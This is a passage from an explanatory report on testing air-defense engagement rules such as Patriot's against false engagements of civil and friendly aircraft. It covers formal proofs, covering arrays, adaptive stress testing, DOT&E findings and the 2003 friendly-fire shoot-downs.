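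The other 97.7 percent were not all safe, because they included points at which no advice could be proved safe. But many of the counterexamples were false alarms, because the researchers assumed in their model that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. When the researchers later allowed for follow-up advice, the number of counterexamples fell from billions to at most hundreds of millions.

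Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, an aircraft was about to climb safely through another's altitude when it received an advisory from the table not to climb, which put the two on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving it.

Testers could apply this approach to a points system like Patriot's by defining a region of flights that the system must never engage automatically, then checking every stored combination of point values and settings against it. Their check would have the same weaknesses as the original. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and an intruder that flew in a straight line, and they did not check the values that ACAS X calculates between the entries in its table.

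Proofs like this have taken a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours, and offers a method that derives the formula for a safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X proof to show how engineers can carry a finished proof over to an equivalent version of a model without starting again. That matters for engagement rules because crews and staff change them often, although a new threshold may change how a rule behaves and so require new proof work.

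### Testing both sides of each threshold

A solver works on the rule as written, so testers also need to check whether the software applies the thresholds correctly. They can test values just below, exactly on, and just above each threshold. All the other conditions should be comfortably met, so that only the value under test decides the result.

The exact value matters because programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least". The example rule requires a speed of more than 350 knots, so an aircraft at exactly 350 is too slow to be hostile. If a programmer typed "at least 350", tests at 349 and 351 would both pass, and only a test at 350 would reveal the mistake.

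Headings need extra care because they wrap around at north. Suppose the site lies on a bearing of 010 degrees from an aircraft flying on a heading of 355. The difference is 15 degrees, so the aircraft meets the third condition. A program that just subtracts one number from the other gets 345 and treats the aircraft as flying somewhere else, which could cause the system to miss an attacker.

Testers should then repeat the tests with simulated sensor data. Suppose the altitudes again arrive every five seconds in 100-foot steps, and "10 seconds" means three updates in a row (at zero, five and 10 seconds). The results are not what the written threshold suggests:

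| Actual descent (feet a minute) | Height lost between updates | Rate the computer calculates | Meets condition 5 for 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 242 feet | 2,400 or 3,600 | No |
| 3,100 | 258 feet | 2,400 or 3,600 | No |
| 3,400 | 283 feet | Usually 3,600, sometimes 2,400 | Yes, perhaps after a delay |
| 3,600 | 300 feet | 3,600 | Yes |

An aircraft descending at 3,100 feet a minute meets the condition in the written rule, but the software misses it because it never gets three high readings in a row. The software's effective threshold is 3,200 feet a minute. This error is harmless for an airliner, but an attacker could exploit it. Someone has to decide whether to correct the software or the written rule.

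Testers can also check the timer's threshold by making a flight meet all six conditions for just under 10 seconds, miss one update, and meet them again. If the software adds the two periods together instead of restarting the timer, the system may fire too early.

Tests of single values take little effort and find many mistakes. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that roughly 40 percent of the failures in a web server each came from a single value, such as an overlong file name. But because these tests change one thing at a time, they miss failures that occur only when two or more unusual values are combined.

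### Covering pairs and triples of values

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if the testers want to be more thorough. Each test covers many combinations at once, so the list can be short.

Take a friendly fighter that is returning fast and steeply through a published corridor toward the site. Three things can vary: whether its transponder works, whether the crew have the corridors switched on, and which mode the system is in. That makes eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

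| Test | Transponder | Corridors | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Off | Automatic |
| 2 | Working | On | Semi-automatic |
| 3 | Dead | Off | Semi-automatic |
| 4 | Dead | On | Automatic |

The example rule passes all four tests in the table, but it would still fire at a fighter with a dead transponder when the corridors are off and the system is in automatic mode. The table includes each pair of those values but never all three together, so testers would need to cover every combination of three values to be sure of finding the problem.

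With more factors, the savings become much larger. Here are eight invented factors with four values each, for a system in automatic mode:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Transponder | Valid encrypted reply; civil code; 7700; no reply |
| Ground speed (knots) | 250; 340; 360; 450 |
| Heading from the site (degrees) | 0; 19; 21; 90 |
| Distance (nautical miles) | 10; 39; 41; 80 |
| Descent (feet a minute) | 0; 2,000; 4,000; 6,000 |
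| Route | In an active corridor; in one that is switched off; on a shortcut; avoiding a storm |
| Data link | Working; delayed; matching tracks wrongly; down |
| Other tracks | 0; 5; 20; 100 |

Eight factors with four values each have 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and one test can include only one of those pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests.

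The real minimum is often higher. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), seven factors with four values each need 21 tests to cover all pairs, so eight factors need at least 21. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. Testers can take an array from NIST's free library. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, counts 21,964 arrays there and warns that some are substantially larger than the smallest known equivalents.

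More thorough coverage requires more tests. For eight factors with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,007 tests that covers every combination of values for any four factors. At one minute per test, the array would take about two days to run, while testing all 1,679,616 combinations would take more than three years.

#### How many factors cause a failure

The argument for covering arrays is that most software failures involve only a few factors. NIST found that one or two factors caused most of the failures it studied, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Its researchers have not seen a failure that involved more than six. They also report several studies in which covering all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

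NIST (2016) names the U.S. Air Force test group at Eglin Air Force Base as one of the first organizations to use the method extensively.

But NIST's evidence is about software bugs, and a false engagement can happen when the software works correctly. Under the example rule, a false engagement requires all six conditions and automatic mode, for a total of seven factors. The finding that bugs rarely involve more than six factors is therefore no reason to expect the same of dangerous flights.

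In the eight-factor example, 2,304 of the 65,536 combinations (about 3.5 percent) meet the whole rule. Testers who picked 21 combinations at random would have a 47 percent chance of picking none of these. A covering array that covers only pairs isn't a random sample, but it could also contain no false engagement. To be sure of testing every combination of the six factors the rule uses, testers would need at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests.

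A solver finds such a combination with far less effort, so covering arrays are better used to vary the conditions around the flight. Testers could take an emergency descent that the solver found and vary the wind, the IFF faults, the data link, the age of the corridor list, the radar coverage and the number of other tracks. They would look for software faults that appear only when, for example, IFF replies are late and the data link has just recovered.

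### Steering a simulator toward likely failures

Covering arrays combine fixed values and don't represent how a flight changes over time. Whether the system fires can depend on the order in which a pilot turns, a transponder drops out for eight seconds, and a track swaps identities with its neighbor. To study these sequences, testers need a simulator of the aircraft, the sensors and the engagement software.

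Testers could run the simulator with random events and wait for a false engagement, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of how engineers validated TCAS and ACAS X, explains that if a failure happens once in a billion encounters, testers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate its probability reliably. Importance sampling speeds this up by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correcting the estimate for that bias.

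Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for a failure to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X. A search algorithm chooses the random events at each step, and every simulated flight gets a score. For air defense, the score could look like this:

score = bonus for a false engagement − how far the flight was from one + log of the likelihood of each step

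The second term applies only if the flight ends without a false engagement. It gives the algorithm something to improve by scoring an airliner that came within 10 knots of meeting the whole rule higher than one that missed by 100 knots. The last term favors likely paths to a false engagement over unlikely ones. Suppose one path needs three independent faults, each with a chance of 1 in 100, while another needs a single event with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The base-10 logs of the two paths' probabilities are −6 and −5, so the second path scores higher.

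The algorithm keeps a tree of the choices it has tried. It spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, but occasionally returns to less-explored ones in case they score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward.

Testers don't need to see inside the engagement software. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how, for ACAS X, the algorithm controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which are the starting numbers that determine which "random" events follow. After each step, the simulator has to output only whether the failure happened, how close it came to happening, and how likely the step was. Testers can replay a failure exactly by using the saved seeds.

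#### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 25. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time.

Most of the failures had several causes. In a typical one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed toward the other. With three aircraft, ACAS X sometimes gave all of them the same climb rate because it coordinated its advice in pairs, and they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. Its developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

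The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Among 27,000 flight paths for each case, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. When an engagement rule changes, testers could use the same technique to search for harmless flights that the new rule engages and the old one doesn't.

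When a search finds no failure, either none exists or the algorithm missed it. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters that produced no near collision. The likelihood scores are useful for comparing encounters, but testers can't read them as failure rates. For example, one encounter's score of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ isn't the chance that it will happen on a given flight.

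The simulator in these experiments had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. It would never reproduce the Tornado or Red Sea shoot-downs, so for air defense the search has to control IFF faults as well.

Katz and colleagues report that researchers have since applied the method to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models. They also note that stress testing gives no guarantees, and that formal proofs give guarantees only under stated assumptions. ACAS X went through stress testing, formal proofs, 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and a nine-month trial in normal operations. Tuning its logic took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment.

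### How a weapon system differs from ACAS X

ACAS X gives advice, and an unnecessary warning does little harm. Its designers gave collisions a large penalty and warnings a small one, and they accepted some very rare collisions because preventing them would have caused too many warnings. An air-defense system can't reduce a serious error by accepting more of a minor one, because an unnecessary shot can kill everyone on an airliner and a missed attack can kill everyone on a ship. A wrong shot is also much harder to correct than wrong advice, which ACAS X can reverse within seconds.

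An air-defense system also faces an enemy. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) come closest to this situation in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treat an encounter as a game in which the other pilot can make any maneuver within set limits, even one that makes a collision more likely, and prove that a safe response still exists. The limits are necessary because no response can guarantee safety against a strictly more maneuverable aircraft.

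Testers of engagement rules need to search for harmless flights and attackers separately. Ranking by likelihood makes sense for airliners, whose pilots aren't trying to look hostile, but not for attackers, because an enemy can choose an unlikely tactic on purpose. Any model of normal traffic would rate a raid in which every aircraft squawks 7700 as very unlikely, and the raid could succeed because it is so unexpected.

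Outsiders could also examine ACAS X much more easily than Aegis or Patriot. The FAA gave researchers the actual software to test, and the published standard includes its logic as computer code. Only people with clearance can run these searches on the real Aegis and Patriot rules, so fewer people will look for mistakes.

The traffic data is the hardest part to transfer. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers built the traffic models for ACAS X from nine months of radar records covering much of the continental United States. Nobody has a comparable record of civil flights in a future war. In wartime, airlines reroute or stop flying, crews take unfamiliar detours, and military aircraft use the airspace that airlines leave, so a flight that is rare in peacetime could become routine. Testers should therefore repeat the search with several guesses about wartime traffic and keep any false engagement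 found under any of them.

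## Running the cases in simulation, on real equipment and in live flight

Once a search has found a dangerous flight, testers need to find out whether the real system would fire at it. They can run the flight against the written rule alone, in a full simulation, on real equipment that receives simulated signals, on real equipment that receives recorded traffic, or with live aircraft. Broadly, each setting is more realistic than the one before but costs more and allows fewer runs. It makes sense to run every case in the cheap settings and keep the expensive ones for cases that depend on real hardware.

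The Tornado's last flight is a useful case to follow through all five. A fighter returns on a normal approach, and its crew has not noticed that the transponder has failed.

### The rule alone and full simulation

Testers can check the rule alone with a short program that contains its conditions. The program represents the returning fighter as a list of values, such as 450 knots, 6,000 feet a minute and "no reply". A laptop can check millions of these lists in minutes, so this method suits any harmless flight that testers can describe in numbers, under any combination of modes and switches. It doesn't test anything that happens before the values reach the rule. Because the tester enters "no reply" directly, the program can't show that faulty IFF equipment on the ship, like the Gettysburg's, might make a fighter with a working transponder seem silent.

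A full simulation adds software models of the aircraft, the radar, the IFF equipment and the data links. The fighter's transponder can drop out for eight seconds in a turn, and a hostile label can appear and vanish. Testers can also make an airliner dive at a battery 500 times in different winds. But the simulation contains only the faults its makers thought to include. If its model of the IFF can only work or fail, it will never produce the old and mismatched replies that the Gettysburg's crew saw.

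The Pentagon expects three checks before it relies on a simulation. Verification checks that the simulation works as its designers specified, validation compares its output with real measurements, and accreditation is an official decision that it is good enough for a particular use. The intended use matters for harmless aircraft, because a radar model that is good enough for ballistic missiles may be a poor guide to how an airliner's track looks in a turn. Ash and colleagues listed several digital simulations of Patriot in their 1996 plan but didn't use any of them as a main source of data, because the simulations dealt mainly with a new interceptor missile.

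### Real equipment with simulated signals

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the system's real computers and displays receive simulated radar and transponder signals. This is the first setting that runs the actual software, so it can reveal a mistyped threshold or a timer that doesn't restart. Patriot uses the Flight Mission Simulator for these tests. For the 1996 trials, each of three batteries was to send three crews, who would sit in a real control van with a real radar set. Each crew would face the same scenario at least twice.

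Testers can also use this setting to simulate attacks that would be too dangerous or expensive to carry out. In 1996, all the anti-radiation missiles were simulated. The returning fighter case suits this setting because the software can process the fighter's descent and a missile's dive in the same scenario, and testers can see whether it tells them apart.

To run that case properly, however, testers need a simulator that models IFF. Without simulated replies, every aircraft in the scenario is silent, and they can't compare a working transponder with a dead one. Simulation also hides faults in the parts it replaces, such as a transponder with a bad power supply or an antenna blocked by the aircraft's own wing.

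The simulator needs the same checks as any other model. According to Ash and colleagues, the Army had used the Flight Mission Simulator extensively in tests since the early 1980s, but nobody had formally verified, validated or accredited it. The test directorate planned to accredit it before the main trials.

### Recorded traffic with firing disabled

Testers can also record the real air traffic around a site for several days and play it back to the system with the launchers disconnected. The recording contains storm detours, survey flights and controllers' shortcuts as often as they occur in real life, as well as kinds of flight that nobody put on the list. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so nearly every hostile label is a mistake for testers to explain.

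The Army has wanted equipment that could support this. The requirements in the 1996 plan call for a built-in recorder that can store at least four hours of continuous data under heavy load, and for recordings good enough to generate scenarios for Patriot's built-in trainers. Public sources don't show whether the Army has ever replayed civil traffic to look for false engagements.

A recording can't react to the system under test. The recorded pilot won't answer a new radio warning, and the recording contains transponder replies only to queries sent at the time. If nobody sent a Mode 4 query during the recording, the returning fighter looks the same whether its transponder was working or dead. Testers also need to know whether the recorder saved radar signals or finished tracks, because replaying finished tracks skips the software that builds them and so can't show that software swapping two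 aircraft's identities.

Emergencies are rare, so a few days of recorded traffic may not include any. Testers can insert a simulated emergency descent into the recording, so that the system is tested on one emergency among hundreds of ordinary flights.

### Live aircraft

Only a live flight tests everything from the transponder to the operator's display. In the returning-fighter case, testers can fly a real jet down the published approach with its transponder working, then with the wrong codes loaded, and then with the transponder off.

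The 1996 plan shows how few such flights even a large trial can provide. A Patriot battalion with three batteries would track live aircraft, without firing at them, in three 72-hour desert exercises. The plan provided for 216 presentations, in each of which an aircraft would fly a set profile for the radar. Of these, 188 represented hostile aircraft and 28 represented friendly ones, with no category for civil aircraft.

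The plan set the engagement mode by type of target, semi-automatic for aircraft and automatic for ballistic missiles, so the friendly flights couldn't test how the system would treat a harmless aircraft in automatic mode. Ash and colleagues planned to vary the weapons control status (hold, tight or free) and the identification mode (manual or automatic). Those settings have six combinations, and each would have had four or five friendly flights if testers had spread them evenly. With so few flights, testers could easily have missed a fault that appears only under one combination and only when a friendly transponder fails. The preliminary cost estimate for the whole trial was about $7.5 million.

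Safety rules further limit which cases can be flown live. The 1996 plan excluded live flights at night, although the Tornado was hit at night. Aviation rules also limited jamming. No airline would let its crew dive toward a missile battery with passengers aboard, but testers could hire an empty business jet to do something similar. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports that the Army doesn't have enough airplanes for air-defense tests, which need live airplanes and helicopters to track.

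Firing real missiles adds little evidence about how the rules treat harmless aircraft, because the targets all stand in for threats. The 1996 plan included two shots, one at a surrogate ballistic missile and one at a drone.

### Scoring each run

In any of these settings, testers need to decide before the run what will count as a failure. This table proposes a test for each step between detection and launch:

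| Step | The run fails if | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The system takes the aircraft for a missile or another wrong kind of object | When the error starts and ends |
| Identification | The system labels the aircraft hostile | The conditions or points that produced the label |
| Recommendation | The system recommends firing or, in automatic mode, puts the aircraft in the queue | The time left to intervene |
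| Order | The system or an operator orders an engagement | Who or what gave the order, and what stopped it, if anything did |
| Correction | A wrong label lasts longer than the agreed limit | The time from the wrong label to the right one |

An "unknown" label should count as a failure only under "weapons free", when the system may fire at unknown tracks.

The time limit for correcting a false hostile label should be shorter than the shortest review time crews are allowed to set. If crews can set that time to zero, as Patriot allowed, even a brief false label is unsafe in automatic mode.

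Suppose testers run five versions of an emergency descent against the example rule, in automatic mode with a 30-second review time. They assume that the system cancels an engagement if the aircraft stops meeting the conditions during the review.

| Run | What happens | Missile launched? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft meets all six conditions for 6 seconds and never gets a hostile label | No |
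| 2 | It has a hostile label for 5 seconds | No |
| 3 | It has a hostile label for 29 seconds, then levels off | No |
| 4 | An operator cancels the engagement with 2 seconds left | No |
| 5 | The system orders a launch, but the launcher fails | No |

Only the first of the five runs is clean, although all five would pass if testers recorded only whether the system fired. In the third, the system came within a second of firing, and it would have fired if the crew had set the review time to 20 seconds. The fourth depended on an alert operator, and tests of the crew would have to measure how often operators are that alert. The fifth is a false engagement because the system automatically ordered a shot at an airliner, and the shot was prevented only because the launcher was broken.

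Launchers do fail in tests. *Patriot*, an article in DOT&E's fiscal year 2012 report, describes an August 2012 flight test in which a launcher fired one missile and then wrongly reported that it had none left.

Shots at harmless aircraft should also be rare, so counting them is a poor way to compare two versions of a rule. Suppose that in 300 runs of each version, the old rule produces 60 false hostile labels and the new one produces 12, but neither leads to a shot. Testers would miss this large improvement if they counted only shots. Logging the labels would also let them work out which condition caused the remaining 12.

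The Army has had the means to keep such a log for decades. In the 1996 trials, Patriot's recorder was to capture messages and every switch the operators pressed. Cameras and microphones would cover the crew, and range instruments would record each aircraft's actual position. The recordings were time-stamped to a common standard so analysts could line them up.

Ash and colleagues also listed separate measures for harmless objects that the system classified as threatening and for those it engaged, a distinction testers need. But they postponed both measures, along with the limit on erroneous engagements, to a later test with newer software. The requirement behind that limit named decoys, spurious targets, artillery shells and friendly missiles, but not friendly or civil aircraft.

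### What the Pentagon's test office found on Patriot

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to assess new weapons independently of the services that buy them. Each year it publishes short articles on individual programs and puts the sensitive results in classified reports. Three of its recommendations on Patriot bear directly on the Tornado case.

DOT&E's fiscal year 2006 article, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, advised the Army to upgrade its hardware-in-the-loop simulators to model IFF and jamming. Three years earlier, a missing IFF reply had contributed to the deaths of two British airmen. The Army had only one simulator available for that year's operational test, which DOT&E considered too few to evaluate a whole battalion properly. The Army expected to have two by 2008 and planned to include friendly aircraft in the simulated traffic.

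In 2005, DOT&E advised the Army to test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises, with large numbers of different aircraft. Such exercises expose Patriot to allied aircraft with different procedures and equipment, and a simulator's makers may not know about all these differences.

The Army's test plan also required it to fly a realistic anti-radiation missile target against Patriot. The Army obtained a suitable target through the Navy but lost it to a higher-priority project. DOT&E wanted the flight partly to check Patriot's ability to defend itself. The data could also help protect friendly aircraft, because testers can't be sure how closely a returning fighter resembles an anti-radiation missile until they have measured how the missile appears on Patriot's radar.

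Here is how the three recommendations fared:

| Advice | Fiscal year 2006 | Fiscal year 2012 | Fiscal year 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model IFF in the simulators | New | Open | No longer on the open list |
| Test in joint and coalition exercises | Open since 2005 | Open | Open |
| Fly an anti-radiation missile target | Required but not flown | Open | Open |

In its 2013 article *Patriot*, DOT&E counted 14 of 21 earlier recommendations as satisfactorily addressed and listed the other seven. The advice on IFF is not among the seven, so the Army had apparently upgraded its simulators by then, about seven years after DOT&E first asked. The article doesn't describe the upgrade or give any results from it.

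The 2012 article also reports that in ground tests, Patriot sometimes failed to transmit messages properly, and batteries had trouble combining their measurements to locate a target. These faults could make batteries disagree about the same aircraft, although DOT&E doesn't link them to any wrong label. DOT&E also found that crews in a flight test had overheard the range's radio traffic as the targets took off. A crew that knows when the targets are coming also knows that anything else on the screen probably isn't one, which makes it too easy to recognize civil and friendly aircraft. DOT&E advised the Army to launch future targets unannounced, at any time within a long window.

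The published results for both years mostly cover whether Patriot hit its targets. In fiscal year 2012, it intercepted six ballistic missiles and five cruise missiles or other air-breathing targets in seven American flight tests. The articles do not report how many friendly or civil aircraft it identified correctly. Their comments on crew training are more relevant to the tests of the crew.

### The newest reports on IBCS, Patriot and Aegis

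The Army is replacing Patriot's command posts with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects several kinds of radars and launchers in one network. A fault in the network's shared air picture could therefore mislead several batteries at once.

IBCS had its main operational test from August 2021 to October 2022. Testers used hardware-in-the-loop runs with accredited simulations, sustained operations with live aircraft, and three missile flights, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* in DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 report. The evaluation covered whether the system gave soldiers what they needed to identify air threats, but the findings are in a classified report.

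A later test campaign, in November 2023, included a new radar for Patriot's missiles. The fiscal year 2024 article, also called *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, reports that DOT&E judged the campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation tools for the radar were immature and unaccredited.

The new radar went through another assessment from July to December 2024. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, from the fiscal year 2025 report, says that the accreditation of the simulations was not valid for that test, so it gave no insight into how well the radar would survive anti-radiation missiles. The test produced enough data on effectiveness against aircraft and cruise missiles, but those results are classified too. So more than 20 years after the Tornado's loss, the Army still lacked a simulation of anti-radiation missiles that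 DOT&E would accept for testing this radar.

More live flying can't fully make up for weak simulations. The article on the Sentinel A4, another Army radar, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that testers rely on simulated air battles because they can't replicate such battles with real aircraft and threats. The same limit applies to a wartime sky crowded with airliners, returning fighters and incoming missiles.

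That annual report has no separate article on Patriot among the Army programs, but it has one on IBCS, whose follow-on testing included a missile flight on 2 October 2025. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers used the system to intercept two maneuvering cruise missiles. That result concerns threats, so an outsider can't tell from it how IBCS would treat an airliner in the same airspace.

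The same volume has an article on the Navy's Aegis modernization program. The volume's missile-defense chapter lists the need for accredited simulations and for better coordination of engagements among the top five challenges for American missile defense, which includes Aegis ships. DOT&E says these challenges are the same as the year before. Public tests may reveal little about harmless aircraft. In an earlier test, in October 2012, Aegis, Patriot and THAAD engaged ballistic and cruise missiles together. DOT&E reported that Aegis missed its target and Patriot hit both of its targets, but gave no result for a friendly or civil track.

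The articles on Patriot, the new radar and the main IBCS test don't give one either. The Army may be keeping good or bad results secret, or it may have too few harmless flights to produce a result, and an outsider can't tell which. Outside scrutiny may also shrink. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the defense secretary cut DOT&E's staff by more than half in 2025, and the office dropped 99 programs from its oversight list.

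### What the counter-drone criteria ask about false alarms

A published standard from a neighboring field shows what a public test of false alarms might look like. *Common Criteria for CUAS Characterization (C4)* (2026), from JIATF 401, the Pentagon task force that coordinates defenses against small drones, sets out common measures so that results from different tests can be compared.

Two of the measures concern mistakes of identity:

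- **False alarm rate** is the number of false drone detections per unit of time.
- **Misidentification rate** is the proportion of drones that the system identifies incorrectly.

The second measure, the misidentification rate, covers only real drones. If the system mistakes a small private airplane for a drone, the error counts as a false alarm but does not change that rate.

The number of false alarms per hour also depends on how much harmless traffic there is. A system that wrongly flags one harmless aircraft in 20 will raise one false alarm every 10 hours on a quiet range where two pass each hour, but two every hour on a busy coast where 40 do. Testers should therefore also report false alarms as a share of the harmless flights they presented, broken down by type, so that good results on a thousand easy cruise flights don't hide a failure on every emergency descent.

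JIATF 401 warns that testing on an empty desert range creates a "dangerous false sense of security" and notes that signals in densely populated areas can cause many nuisance alarms. But its sample test matrix contains only drones on scouting or attack missions, with no birds, airliners or friendly drones. An evaluator who copied the matrix would measure false alarms only from objects that happened to fly past during the test.

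The criteria also require evaluators to write down numerical limits before the test, so they cannot choose limits the system has already met. Each key requirement gets a minimum acceptable value and a more ambitious goal. The sample requirements for detecting and identifying drones include range, accuracy and the number of targets, but no limit on false alarms. Evaluators can add one, but a team that followed only the samples would measure false alarms without having decided how many were acceptable.

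JIATF 401 asks evaluators to time each step from detection to defeat against a common clock instead of recording a simple pass or fail, which is the most useful part of its criteria for air defense. In its example, one system scores eight kills and another seven, but the first takes much longer to go from decision to action when many drones attack at once. Testers could time each step for an airliner in the same way, from the first false label to its correction, and compare how long the label lasts on a quiet day and during a raid.

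## Testing whether the crew can stop a wrong engagement

In automatic mode, a person's veto is the last protection for an airliner that the system has labeled hostile. In one of the five scored runs in the previous section, an operator cancelled the engagement with two seconds left. That counts in the crew's favor only if other crews would do the same without being warned to expect something unusual.

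To stop a wrong engagement, a person has to notice that the label may be wrong, find information that contradicts it, and act in time. In an invented example, crews question 90 percent of false hostile labels, find contrary evidence in 80 percent of those cases, and cancel before launch in 75 percent of the cases where they find it.

chance of stopping the shot = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54

Each figure sounds reassuring, but the system would still fire at nearly half of the harmless aircraft.

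The time a crew has to stop an engagement depends on the system's settings. If they take 5 seconds to notice a label, 15 to check another source and 5 to agree on what it means, a 30-second review time leaves them 5 seconds. With a 20-second review time, they would be 5 seconds too late.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that shows how much the operator's review time matters. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits level 5. Its automatic mode fits level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the operator. Setting the review time to zero moves automatic mode close to level 7, although the display would still show the same mode name.

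### The loss of a Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado in March 2003, some commanders wanted another check before their batteries fired again. According to Hawley, units put their launchers in standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reports that in his last e-mail home he had listed American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Near Karbala, Patriot falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

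The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where its target should have been, it switched on its own seeker, found White's jet and killed him.

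Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the command center accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the center ordered two missiles launched. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same findings, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but gives no details.

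The accounts may agree about the order, since an official summary could reasonably describe an order to ready the launchers as an order to fire if readying them was bound to cause a launch. They disagree about what the radar detected. Hawley wrote in 2017 that no aircraft was behind the false track, but ten years earlier he had written, as Central Command did, that the batteries misclassified the jet. His later account explains more, but the full investigation reports are classified, so outsiders can't tell which is right. Testers should cover both possibilities. Simulating a returning jet can reveal misclassification, but producing a false track requires simulating the interference.

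Hawley also says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the director didn't deserve a reprimand because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Still, a crew's last chance to intervene comes while the missile is in flight, so testers should record whether anyone tries to abort the engagement.

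### Why each setting looked safe

Automatic mode seemed safe while the launchers were in standby, because a launcher in standby can't fire. But with the batteries in automatic mode, readying a launcher could make it fire without anyone authorizing the shot. The director still thought of readying the launchers as harmless preparation, which it is when a person has to authorize each shot.

A test team could easily have missed this. These four tests cover every pair of values for the three things that mattered:

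| Test | Engagement mode | Launchers | False missile track | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic | Standby | Yes | No launch |
| 2 | Automatic | Ready | No | No launch |
| 3 | Semi-automatic | Standby | No | No launch |
| 4 | Semi-automatic | Ready | Yes | No launch unless a person authorizes it |

The table leaves out the fatal combination of automatic mode, ready launchers and a false track. There are only eight combinations, so testers can run all of them.

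Testers should also start with the launchers in standby and a false track already on the screen. If the launchers are ready from the start, a launch looks like automatic mode working as intended. Testers should ask the director to predict what will happen when the launchers go to ready, have the director give the order, and compare the prediction with the result. They should also check when the review time starts. If it starts when the track becomes eligible for engagement, it could run out while the launchers are still in standby, leaving no time for a veto after the order.

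The Army later found a better way to get a second look, a setting called Weapon Safe. Under this setting, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. Testers could put a real missile and a false track on the screen together to check that consent to one engagement doesn't also authorize the other.

### The assumption that operators would catch the errors

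In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the human factors in the two losses. He wanted to know how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

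Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but this assumption was "never verified empirically during testing." Designers had paid little attention to which tasks the software would leave to operators or whether people could do them.

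Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of Patriot assessments by the Army's human-factors specialists. They found that the early reports dealt mainly with controls, display symbols and questionnaires, and that the methods had changed little as the software took over more of the work. Questionnaires are a poor way to find problems with new automated functions because operators who don't fully understand a function can't report what they are missing. When tests showed that crews were struggling, officials usually called it a training problem to fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed it.

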